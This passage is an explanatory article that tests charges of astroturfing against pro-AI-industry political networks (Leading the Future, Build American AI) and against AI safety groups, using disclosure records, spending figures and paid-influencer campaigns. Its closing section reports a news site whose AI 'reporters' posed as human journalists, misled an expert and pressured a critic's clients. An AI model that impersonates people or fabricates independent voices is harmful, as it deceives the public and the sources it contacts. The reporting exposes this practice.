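# Is AI industry political spending astroturfing? Leading the Future, Build American AI and the charges against AI safety groups

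## What astroturfing is and how to test for it

Astroturfing means making a sponsored political campaign look like the spontaneous action of ordinary or independent people. The name contrasts AstroTurf, a brand of synthetic grass, with "grassroots". The accusation is now common in the American fight over how to regulate artificial intelligence. In August 2025, investors and executives from the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light regulation and a single national rulebook in place of state AI laws. Critics call its work astroturfing. Its defenders say the same of AI safety advocacy, much of it funded by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the AI company Anthropic. Judging either charge requires a definition that some political campaigns meet and others don't.

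The usual story traces the word to Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas. In 1985 Bentsen received a pile of letters opposing a plan to raise taxes on alcohol, and supposedly remarked that "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astroturf". *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) retells the story in a review of the research, without vouching for it, and points out that it leaves open how the letters were produced. The alcohol lobby might have written and posted every letter itself, paid someone else to, or drafted letters that real citizens then signed. Scholars still disagree about how many of these quite different acts the word covers.

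*Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) gives a much-cited definition of political astroturfing as a "centrally coordinated disinformation campaign" whose participants "pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently". The second half of the definition is more accurate than the first, because the deception is about who is speaking and how many of them there are. As Alloing and colleagues observe, an astroturf message can be true, and a politician who publishes falsehoods under their own name is not astroturfing.

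Paying for advocacy does not meet this definition. Edward Walker, a sociologist who studied the consultants companies hire to drum up public support, told the political scientist Henry Farrell that the idea of spontaneous grassroots action was always something of a myth, because effective organising takes money and staff. Walker reserves "astroturfing" for campaigns that heavily reward people for taking part, feign mass support while concealing one or a few sponsors, or use forgery, fraud or misrepresentation. A company that openly identifies itself and recruits people who have their own reasons to agree does none of this. Walker thinks this approach also gets better results, because watchdogs and opponents so often expose fake campaigns.

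Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, offer an economic reason to care about concealment even when the people are real and the payment is legal. They define astroturf lobbying as a firm covertly subsidising a like-minded group to lobby when it normally would not, and they model a lawmaker who doesn't know how much harm a project will do. Because lobbying takes time and money, the lawmaker can learn something from the group's decision to lobby at all.

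A small example using their equations shows how. Suppose the harm is either 0 or 2, and the lawmaker wants a rule exactly as strict as the harm. The group knows the true harm and wants a rule 2 points looser than the lawmaker does. Its dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the rule it gets and the rule it wants. If lobbying produces a rule of 0 and silence produces a rule of 2, lobbying spares the group 12 points of dissatisfaction when the project is harmless, but only 4 when it is harmful. A group whose lobbying costs between 4 and 12 points will therefore lobby only for harmless projects, and the lawmaker can trust it. If the firm secretly pays enough of the bill to bring the group's own cost below 4, the group lobbies either way, and a lawmaker who still takes lobbying as a sign that the project is harmless will loosen the rule on a harmful one. Lyon and Maxwell conclude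 that compulsory disclosure of such payments would help lawmakers, but only to a limited extent, because firms have other ways to make lobbying less informative, such as openly paying their opponents to lobby differently, which Lyon and Maxwell call the "bear hug".

### Four tests

Alloing and colleagues sort campaigns by whether the sponsor is open about its role and whether the members of the public who take part are what they seem. They count a campaign that meets both conditions as a genuine mobilisation. Splitting these two questions further gives four tests.

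- The sponsor test: can the audience find out who paid for the message? Working Families for Wal-Mart, a group dating from about 2005, failed because it misrepresented the fact that Wal-Mart was its only funder, as Walker told Farrell.
- The purpose test: does the message reveal the issue that the sponsor is paying to influence? People for the West!, which drew 96% of its 1992 funding from corporate sponsors such as mining companies with a stake in keeping an 1872 law that let them mine public land cheaply, described itself as a campaign "supporting western communities", according to Lyon and Maxwell.
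- The voice test: are speakers who appear independent in fact paid, scripted or invented? During South Korea's 2012 presidential election the country's intelligence service ran Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary citizens, the case that Keller and colleagues studied.
- The support test: is the popular support that the campaign claims real, and does it match measured public opinion? *Trend Alert* (2021) describes a political organisation in India that marshalled volunteers to push its messages into Twitter's list of trending topics during a general election.

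A campaign is astroturfing if it fails the voice test or the support test, or if it hides its sponsor while posing as a body of citizens. Alloing and colleagues give the example of Friends of Glass, which presented itself as a movement of European consumers who like glass bottles. Its supporters were real, but neither its website nor its Facebook page made clear that a public relations agency working for bottle manufacturers ran it. A campaign with fake speakers is astroturfing even if it is open about its sponsor. Alloing and colleagues also count tweets supposedly from Amazon employees that argued against a union, although the tweets were obviously on Amazon's side.

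Failing only the purpose test is a lesser fault. An advertisement that attacks a candidate over immigration, when its sponsor cares only about bank regulation, misleads viewers about why they are seeing it, but it does not impersonate anybody. Nor does a group that keeps its donors secret but does not claim to be a citizens' movement. Voters have good reason to object to the secrecy, but their objection is to undisclosed money. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) describes astroturfing as obscuring both the "who" and the "why" of a message, but it is mainly the false "who" that makes a campaign astroturfing.

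The support test needs the most care. Many honest campaigns argue for unpopular things, so an unfavorable poll proves nothing unless the campaign claims to speak for the public. Real people can also lend their names to a manufactured show of support. Lyon and Maxwell reproduce a consultant's account of a phone bank that asked people whether they would write a letter to a politician, offered to write it for them, and copied it out on "little kitty cat stationery" if the signatory was an elderly woman. The signatories more or less agreed with the letters. The astroturfing was in the different stamps and envelopes, which were meant to make one company's mailing look like many people's separate decisions. The Indian volunteers in *Trend Alert* present a similar difficulty, because the paper considers their support genuine, unlike that of the social media workers whom Michael Bloomberg's presidential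 campaign paid to post. The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* is right that the line between astroturf and grassroots support is often harder to find than people expect.

Applying the voice test depends mostly on evidence. Keller and colleagues could study the Korean accounts because court proceedings had published a list of them. They found that the operation had little effect on political discussion on Twitter, and that traces of coordination between accounts exposed it better than anything about a single account. Generative AI makes such evidence scarcer. *Contextual Confidence* cites an experiment in which state legislators could not tell emails written by AI from emails written by people.

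### What US law makes public

In the United States, the sponsor test is easier to apply to some kinds of organisation than to others. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. It must name its donors in reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may campaign on issues and, within limits, in elections. It usually does not have to publish its donors. People call its political spending "dark money" when the original donors stay hidden.

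Super PACs and nonprofits can give money to each other. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing names the nonprofit as the donor, but not the people who funded the nonprofit. When a super PAC gives to a nonprofit, the transfer is public. According to FEC records reported in Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*, Leading the Future had given $500,000 to Build American AI, its allied 501(c)(4), by the end of 2025. But the nonprofit can pool that money with gifts from donors it need not name, and outsiders then generally cannot tell whose money paid for which advertisement.

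Consultants who generate letters and phone calls for clients leave even less of a record. Walker found nearly 40% of the Fortune 500 on their client lists, and told Farrell that federal lobbying law generally does not regulate the work. Senator Carl Levin sponsored legislation that would have made companies disclose what they spend on such campaigns, but Lyon and Maxwell report that lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill.

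### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a different charge. It means that a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. It does not require disguise, because a company can win favourable rules through open lobbying and publicly disclosed donations.

Lobbying is the easiest part to measure because companies report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. In the table below, the 2025 figures for Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Anthropic's 2025 figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The early 2026 figures come from Tech Oversight, another critic of the industry, and the spring figures come from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in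 Washington* (Stan, 2026).

| Federal lobbying, $ million | All of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

By the end of June, Anthropic had already spent more than in the whole of 2025. Meta's spending has gradually fallen from a high level, and Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, put it at $5.9 million for the third quarter. For the other three companies, Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* gives a combined third-quarter total of about $7.5 million, up 22% from the previous quarter. That total can't go in the table because it implies a little over $6 million for the second quarter, while the companies' figures above add up to $4.4 million, so the two counts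 must cover different things.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes a strong version of the capture argument. Super PAC money can decide who can run a viable campaign and who wins a close race. It can then affect whether the winner supports a bill that the donors oppose, and lobbyists keep pressing the donors' case once the winner is in office. The companies tend to get the policies they paid for, while everyone else's concerns get lower priority. The argument doesn't require a hidden sponsor, and Campaign Legal Center itself calls the AI donors' spending "an open effort" to elect helpful candidates.

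Issue One judges the industry's 2025 lobbying by its outcomes and says it "paid off". Its main evidence is President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, which also provided for a task force to challenge those laws in court. Issue One also says that roughly 80% of Americans support rules on AI safety and data security even if they slow development.

Spending does not prove influence. The order came after the companies lobbied, but the lobbying may have caused it or the administration may have agreed with them all along. In Issue One's own figures, higher spending does not consistently go with better outcomes. Nvidia raised its lobbying nearly eightfold in 2025 and won several policy victories. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut its lobbying by about a fifth in the same year, and the White House kept postponing the legal deadline for TikTok's sale. Anthropic more than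 quadrupled its spending between early 2025 and early 2026, and Fortune (2026) describes its relationship with the White House in that later quarter as rocky.

Bills may also prompt lobbying, rather than result from it. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the current session, according to a count that Project On Government Oversight cites, and companies hire lobbyists when bills threaten them. The totals also don't show what the companies asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, Stan reports, and some AI companies favour more oversight. Better evidence would tie a particular request to a particular change in the law. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) comes closest. It says that Meta tried to have immunity from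 child-safety claims written into the Kids Online Safety Act, but this describes only an attempt to change the law.

### The cryptocurrency industry's model

Leading the Future follows a pattern that cryptocurrency companies set in the 2024 elections. Fairshake, a super PAC, and its affiliates made crypto the biggest industry spender in that year's general election. Coinbase, the most popular American crypto exchange, was one of Fairshake's largest donors and also created Stand With Crypto, a 501(c)(4) that organised supporters. According to Transformer, Stand With Crypto gave candidates letter grades for their positions on crypto and set up local chapters whose members wrote to and phoned their representatives. It also visited the Capitol at least four times to argue for policies that Fairshake's donors wanted. The two organisations had no formal connection but often acted in parallel. Chris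 Lehane, a former Clinton White House lawyer who is now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, is often credited with designing the combined strategy.

Fairshake is a super PAC and has to name its donors, so it raises little difficulty under the sponsor test. Stand With Crypto is a harder case. According to Transformer, its value was that the industry could point to everyday people instead of megadonors, and politicians who dismissed the campaign risked appearing to dismiss constituents. Transformer also maintains that a significant bloc of crypto voters never existed. These claims can both be true, because signing up to a list takes only a few clicks. By Lyon and Maxwell's reasoning, an act that takes so little effort gives a lawmaker very little evidence of conviction. The same doubt applies to Build American AI's list of supporters.

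Fairshake's election results need similar caution. After the November 2026 midterms, its spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races where it spent money, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%). (White's total of 84 wins in 92 races differs slightly from Fairshake's.) Safe races account for nearly all of the overall success rate, which would still have been 80% if Fairshake had lost all 18 competitive races.

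The record looks worse when measured in dollars instead of races. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. The industry did better in primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million that crypto super PACs put into competitive primaries and runoffs backed winners. Fairshake lost three out of four competitive general elections. White argues that much of these committees' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, which gives the committees a reason to exaggerate their success. In 2024 Fairshake claimed credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown won in 2026 even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate.

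## Who pays for the AI industry's election campaigns, and what voters are told

Leading the Future started with a promise of $100 million and two leaders from opposite parties. Josh Vlasto has worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and is a spokesman for Fairshake. Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and runs Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) lists the first backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity.

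The main committee buys few advertisements itself and mostly passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans. Each had received $20 million by late October 2026, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

### The donors

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. These gifts total $75 million, but Koltai, citing FEC filings, puts the money from the Brockmans, the firm and its founders at $125 million.

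The larger figure, $125 million, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the accounts. The main committee had spent about $52 million by late October. It held $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, and reported no new donations in the following quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Unless donors gave tens of millions directly to its affiliates, the network can't have raised much more than $84 million. The $125 million may include pledges that donors never paid.

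At least one large pledge fell through. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In June 2026 Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time", and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that OpenAI employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Hashim and Irwin cite a colleague of Conway's who said that he came to regret his donation.

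The network passes the sponsor test. A voter who sees an advertisement from Think Big can look up its filings and find Leading the Future, whose own filings list Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Few voters will do this, and a name like American Mission gives them no reason to. But reporters traced the donors within months, and candidates targeted by the network used the donors' names in their own campaigns.

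### The backers' case

The network says that it supports AI regulation and wants Congress to write it. The argument against leaving regulation to the states is that a developer usually releases the same AI model everywhere, so fifty legislatures could each attach their own definitions, reporting duties and penalties to one product, and the strictest large state could end up setting the terms for the whole country. A company the size of Google can pay lawyers to keep track of these rules, but a start-up may stay out of the market. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, added that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", and with it American economic strength and national security. He and the network had China in mind as the rival.

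Vlasto and Moffatt also presented the network as a response to an existing campaign. In their launch statement, they described "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI deployment and create a patchwork of regulation, and said their organisation would be "the counterforce". Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, largely agrees. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that the super PAC was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in state legislation, and that none of this would necessarily have happened without that involvement.

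The order of events only partly supports this. Anthropic tentatively backed an amended California AI safety bill in 2024, a year before the super PAC existed. But in elections, the industry's network came first. Public First, the rival network that Anthropic backs, launched months later explicitly to counter it.

The case for a single rulebook depends on Congress writing one. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a proposal to bar states from making their own AI rules for ten years, which the Senate dropped after opposition from both parties. The moratorium would have stopped state laws whether or not federal rules replaced them. Later that year Leading the Future and its nonprofit ally Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress is gridlocked and that states can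 act sooner. If they are right about Congress, preemption without a federal standard would leave very few rules. Hashim and Irwin cite such preemption as a position that has become untenable because voters want AI regulated.

### Whether OpenAI is a sponsor

Brockman is OpenAI's president, so applying the sponsor test also means asking whether the $25 million came from a rich individual or, in effect, from the company. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, says that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directs the super PAC nor sees how it operates. It also asks groups that campaign on AI to "be honest about whom they represent" and to avoid astroturfing.

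That account omits Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the super PAC, its party arms and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles also believe Lehane picked Vlasto as co-leader, and neither organisation denied it when asked. OpenAI acknowledges that Lehane advised on the super PAC while it was being set up, but says he is not involved in it now.

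People within the network have given conflicting accounts of whether OpenAI funds it. On May 3 Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, told Transformer by text message that four separate entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When a reporter later asked who did what, Leamer replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt said that neither the network nor any of its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

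These statements need not all conflict. A super PAC would have to list a gift from OpenAI in its FEC filings, and reports based on those filings name Brockman, not the company. Leamer's organisation gets money from Leading the Future, and he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for OpenAI's president. Even so, someone paid by the network regarded a gift made in a "personal capacity" as corporate money that carried influence. The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI secretly paid, but it makes Brockman's politics look less separate from the company's than the June statement suggests.

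Transformer also notes that the network's positions changed when OpenAI's did. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill, SB 315, and Build American AI endorsed it shortly afterwards, although another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it. OpenAI may have influenced Build American AI, or both could have been responding to the same polls.

### The Delaware companies

The filings give much less detail about where the money went. On May 5, 2026, the watchdog Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against the super PACs Think Big and American Mission. Think Big had reported paying 96.8% of its disbursements, over $6.4 million, to a company called Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had reported paying 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to another called Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day, a few weeks before the super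 PACs began spending millions on advertising, and both gave mail centres as their official locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

The sums grew quickly, and by late October American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept.

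Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that the arrangement is illegal because committees must report who actually receives their money and for what. The two companies supposedly supplied everything from advertising production to consulting, which the watchdog finds implausible for firms with no public presence. It infers that they pass the money on to established vendors that want to hide their work for the AI industry, or for a network that serves both parties.

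The complaint is about hidden payees, and the donors remain as visible as before. The same article describes a clearer failure of the sponsor test by a super PAC called Lead Left, which timed its filings so voters could not learn who funded it until after the primaries it was trying to influence. Hidden payees still make the voice test harder to apply, because a payment to a public relations firm or an influencer recruiter would be hidden behind the same two company names. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. No authority has ruled on the complaint, because the FEC had too few commissioners in October to act on it.

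### Advertisements that leave out AI

The same donors paid for Think Big, which told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, which promoted the Republican Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns from the AI super PACs and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI.

The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 airing a pro-Gober advertisement. The advertisement came closest to mentioning AI in a line about investing in Texas technology to "defeat China". American Mission accounted for nearly half of all advertising on Gober's behalf. Another of its advertisements said that Jessica Steinmann would "promote and advance American innovation", back the police and make life more affordable. Both candidates won their primaries.

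These advertisements fail the purpose test. So do the Texas advertisements that Public First's super PACs ran for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, which also left out AI and appealed to opposite views of Trump.

The sponsors may have left AI out of their advertisements because few people vote on it. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance. The candidates weren't hiding their views, since Steinmann's website has a section on AI. But the sponsors also had another reason to stay quiet about AI. In a Data for Progress poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had backed. The Guardrails Alliance commissioned that poll and had an interest in the result, so the exact share is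 open to some doubt.

Kovacevich describes much of the spending on both sides as a signal to other politicians about what happens to those who lead a push for AI regulation. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry that has spent heavily on elections, and may fear angering it. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, is more sceptical of the spending's influence, because the super PACs mostly back candidates who already agree with them.

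Meta, the owner of Facebook, also pays for election campaigns, and its interest is easier to identify. A super PAC it backs spent more than $1.2 million on Texas state primaries, including races for the legislature and comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Meta owns AI data centre campuses in Texas, and the leaders of both chambers of the legislature have made data centre development a priority for the 2027 session.

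### The New York 12th District

AI was a prominent subject in one race, the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a former computer engineer. He had led the RAISE Act, a state law that requires major AI companies to file reports on their safeguards against "catastrophic" risks, meaning those that could injure more than 50 people. One example is an AI system that helps someone engineer a new virus.

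Leading the Future opposed the original bill, accepted the modified version that became law, and still set out to defeat Bores. It called his views extreme. Newsday (2026) reports that it also argued Bores was the only candidate in the race who was "bought and paid for". Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Rival candidates repeated the charge in debates. Bores told voters that AI megadonors had pledged $10 million to stop him. A voter who followed the race would have learned who was paying and why, even if individual advertisements left some of this out.

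Published spending totals for the race differ because they count different groups. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two main networks together spent $21.3 million. (Think Big's payments to Lantern coincidentally total the same amount.) Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Rogelberg counts every super PAC that favours AI safety rules.

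| $ million | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge, two networks | 13.2 (implied) | 8.1 | 21.3 |
| Stan, two networks | about 15 | 8.1 | about 23 |
| Rogelberg, all AI super PACs | 19 | 8 | 27 |

The sum spent against Bores is almost the same in each count. Subtracting it from Sledge's total leaves about $13.2 million in support, nearly $2 million less than Stan's rounded figure. The two counts may treat some late or shared spending differently. Most of the gap between the $15 million and $19 million figures could be the roughly $3.5 million that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged on Bores's behalf. On any of these counts, the groups supporting Bores spent between 1.6 and 2.4 times as much as Leading the Future.

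Bores lost anyway, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. It is hard to credit the industry's money with this, because Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act, and on election night he told the two AI companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Before the vote, Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had said "We win either way" about the choice between Bores and Lasher.

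Leading the Future has since endorsed the RAISE Act, according to Transformer. By then, OpenAI had suggested that the law could help set the standard for federal legislation. The endorsement makes it hard to explain the $8 million as a dispute over what the law says. Better explanations are a wish to deter other legislators and the rivalry between companies. In a report carried by WYSU (2026), White said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores thought the attack had backfired because it "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

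### The November results

Both networks pulled back after New York. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, much of it on safe seats. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

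Its only large expenditure on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Across the whole cycle, AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker. Stan reports that most of the Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost.

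The losses are weak evidence of the money's own effect. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and many of those Republicans might have lost anyway. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day, which suggests that association with the industry had become a burden to the candidates it supported. Nor do the losses show that the campaigns were astroturfed, since a campaign can win or lose whether or not it is astroturfed. In October, before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

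## Whether the industry's voices and public support are real

Leading the Future's super PACs disclose their donors and do not present themselves as citizens' movements. The charge of astroturfing is stronger against Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), which runs issue ads and claims hundreds of thousands of grassroots supporters.

The group did not hide its origins. At its launch, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it was an offshoot of the super PAC and planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. Moffatt and Vlasto promised that it would "expose and challenge the misinformation" of "ideological groups". Build American AI ran the $10 million campaign for federal preemption under its own name, and anyone who looked the name up could quickly learn that AI investors were behind it.

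In 2026 the group turned to data centres, which had become unpopular in many places where companies wanted to build them. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, the group had about $50 million in cash and would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, paying for advertising, research and "grassroots engagement". It argued that data centres should benefit local communities first, and praised Texas for making companies pay for what they consume. It also set up another super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who agree.

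The source of the $50 million is unclear. By late October, Leading the Future's main committee had spent only about $12 million beyond what it passed to Think Big and American Mission, so if the group's figure is right, at least $38 million came from elsewhere. Direct gifts to the nonprofit would also explain most of the gap between the $84 million and $125 million estimates of what the network has raised. Outsiders can't check this because the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors.

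### The supporter list

In early 2026 Build American AI announced that it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates" and wanted a million "activists" by Memorial Day. It told Axios that it had built the list through online petitions and digital outreach (*AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*). Its supporters call congressional offices, sign petitions and send letters, but do not donate. The network's leaders later put the total at close to a million.

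Using advertising data from Google and Meta, Transformer estimated that by the beginning of March the sign-up advertisements had drawn 10 to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000. If the advertisements produced the whole list of 500,000 names, each name cost $1.00 to $1.20, and roughly one view in 20 to 24 led to a sign-up. If half the names came from other outreach, each name from the advertisements cost $2.00 to $2.40. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the campaign.

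A popular cause should be cheap to recruit for, because many of the people who see the advertisement already agree with it, so a low price is not suspicious in itself. What people thought they were agreeing to matters more. The advertisements asked them to help American AI "beat China" and to "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home" by entering their contact details. Some said that "Congress must act now" or called for a national standard, which could appeal to someone who wants strict regulation, but the group's template letter to legislators says "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". Other advertisements said more clearly that the group opposed separate AI rules in each state.

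Transformer thinks that plenty of the people on the list are real, so Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival Public First network, went too far when he called it "vaporware", a word for software that a company announces but never delivers. Recruiting supporters through advertisements under the group's own name isn't astroturfing either, because Walker's definition allows for it when people have their own reasons to agree. But Build American AI presents a mailing list as a body of activists. A person who typed an email address into a form about beating China has not clearly endorsed federal preemption, and may never do anything else for the group. The number of letters they wrote and calls they made without further prompting would be much better evidence of support.

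### Paid influencers

In spring 2026 the marketing agency SM4, working for Build American AI, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. It approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, and she described the campaign in WIRED in May. Several other creators confirmed to her that they had received similar offers. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reprints much of her article.

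Build American AI supplied sample lines for the videos. In one, the speaker begins "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", then worries that China would get personal data "from me and my kids". In early April, two family-life influencers, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, told their followers that it was important to build AI in America. Both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser. A briefing document shows that the group next wanted to reach left-leaning political commentators, business and technology leaders, and male lifestyle influencers.

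The link to the network is strong here, because the agency said that it reported directly to Vlasto, as Transformer recounts.

The advertising label was partial disclosure, because followers could see that somebody had paid for the video but not who. The campaign therefore fails the sponsor test. It also fails the voice test, because people follow family influencers who seem like ordinary parents, and an industry group was offering these influencers money and a script about what they had "just learned". The influencers may well have believed what they said, as the people who signed the letters on kitty cat stationery more or less did.

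A larger set of paid posts has a weaker connection to the group. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, followed tracking links in posts on X to a marketing company called Urban Legend. It found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns and more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid. Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship, but one was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI.

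That single post is not enough to show that Build American AI was behind the rest. A common theme was that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke", which would be an odd message for a network whose largest donors include OpenAI's president. Other campaigns promoted Nvidia's chip sales to China, while Build American AI was paying people to warn about China. Urban Legend, which declined to comment, works for many clients with conflicting aims.

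### The investigators

Much of the evidence about fake speakers comes from people with an interest in the dispute. The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against OpenAI's conduct, publishes Model Republic. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* calls the group an AI safety nonprofit. The group's executive director, Tyler Johnston, says an anonymous account connected with the same political operation also attacked Johnston personally. Transformer's reporters cover both sides, but its weekly briefing argues for formal regulation of AI, as in *Government control of AI has begun*.

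These interests are a reason to prefer the network's own admissions and evidence that others can check, such as published computer code. Both exist for some of the claims that follow.

### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation. Chen asked for comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus, and would only conduct the interview in writing. Calvin passed the email to Johnston, who concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly a computer program. *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, an article by the campaign group PauseAI, says the same reporter had contacted the group in February.

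The site had published 94 articles since late December and described them as "independent reporting". Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed 69% of them as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detectors can be wrong, but the site's code also suggests that AI was used to write the articles. It contained a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The operators also published 42 articles that the site's automated reviewer had marked as needing revision, according to the site's publicly accessible records.

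At least one expert seems to have been misled. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had shared his thoughts with what he called a production of independent journalists. The site also put pressure on John Sherman, an industry critic and AI safety advocate who runs a video firm. It listed the firm's clients and said it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with the firm after remarks Sherman made on a podcast.

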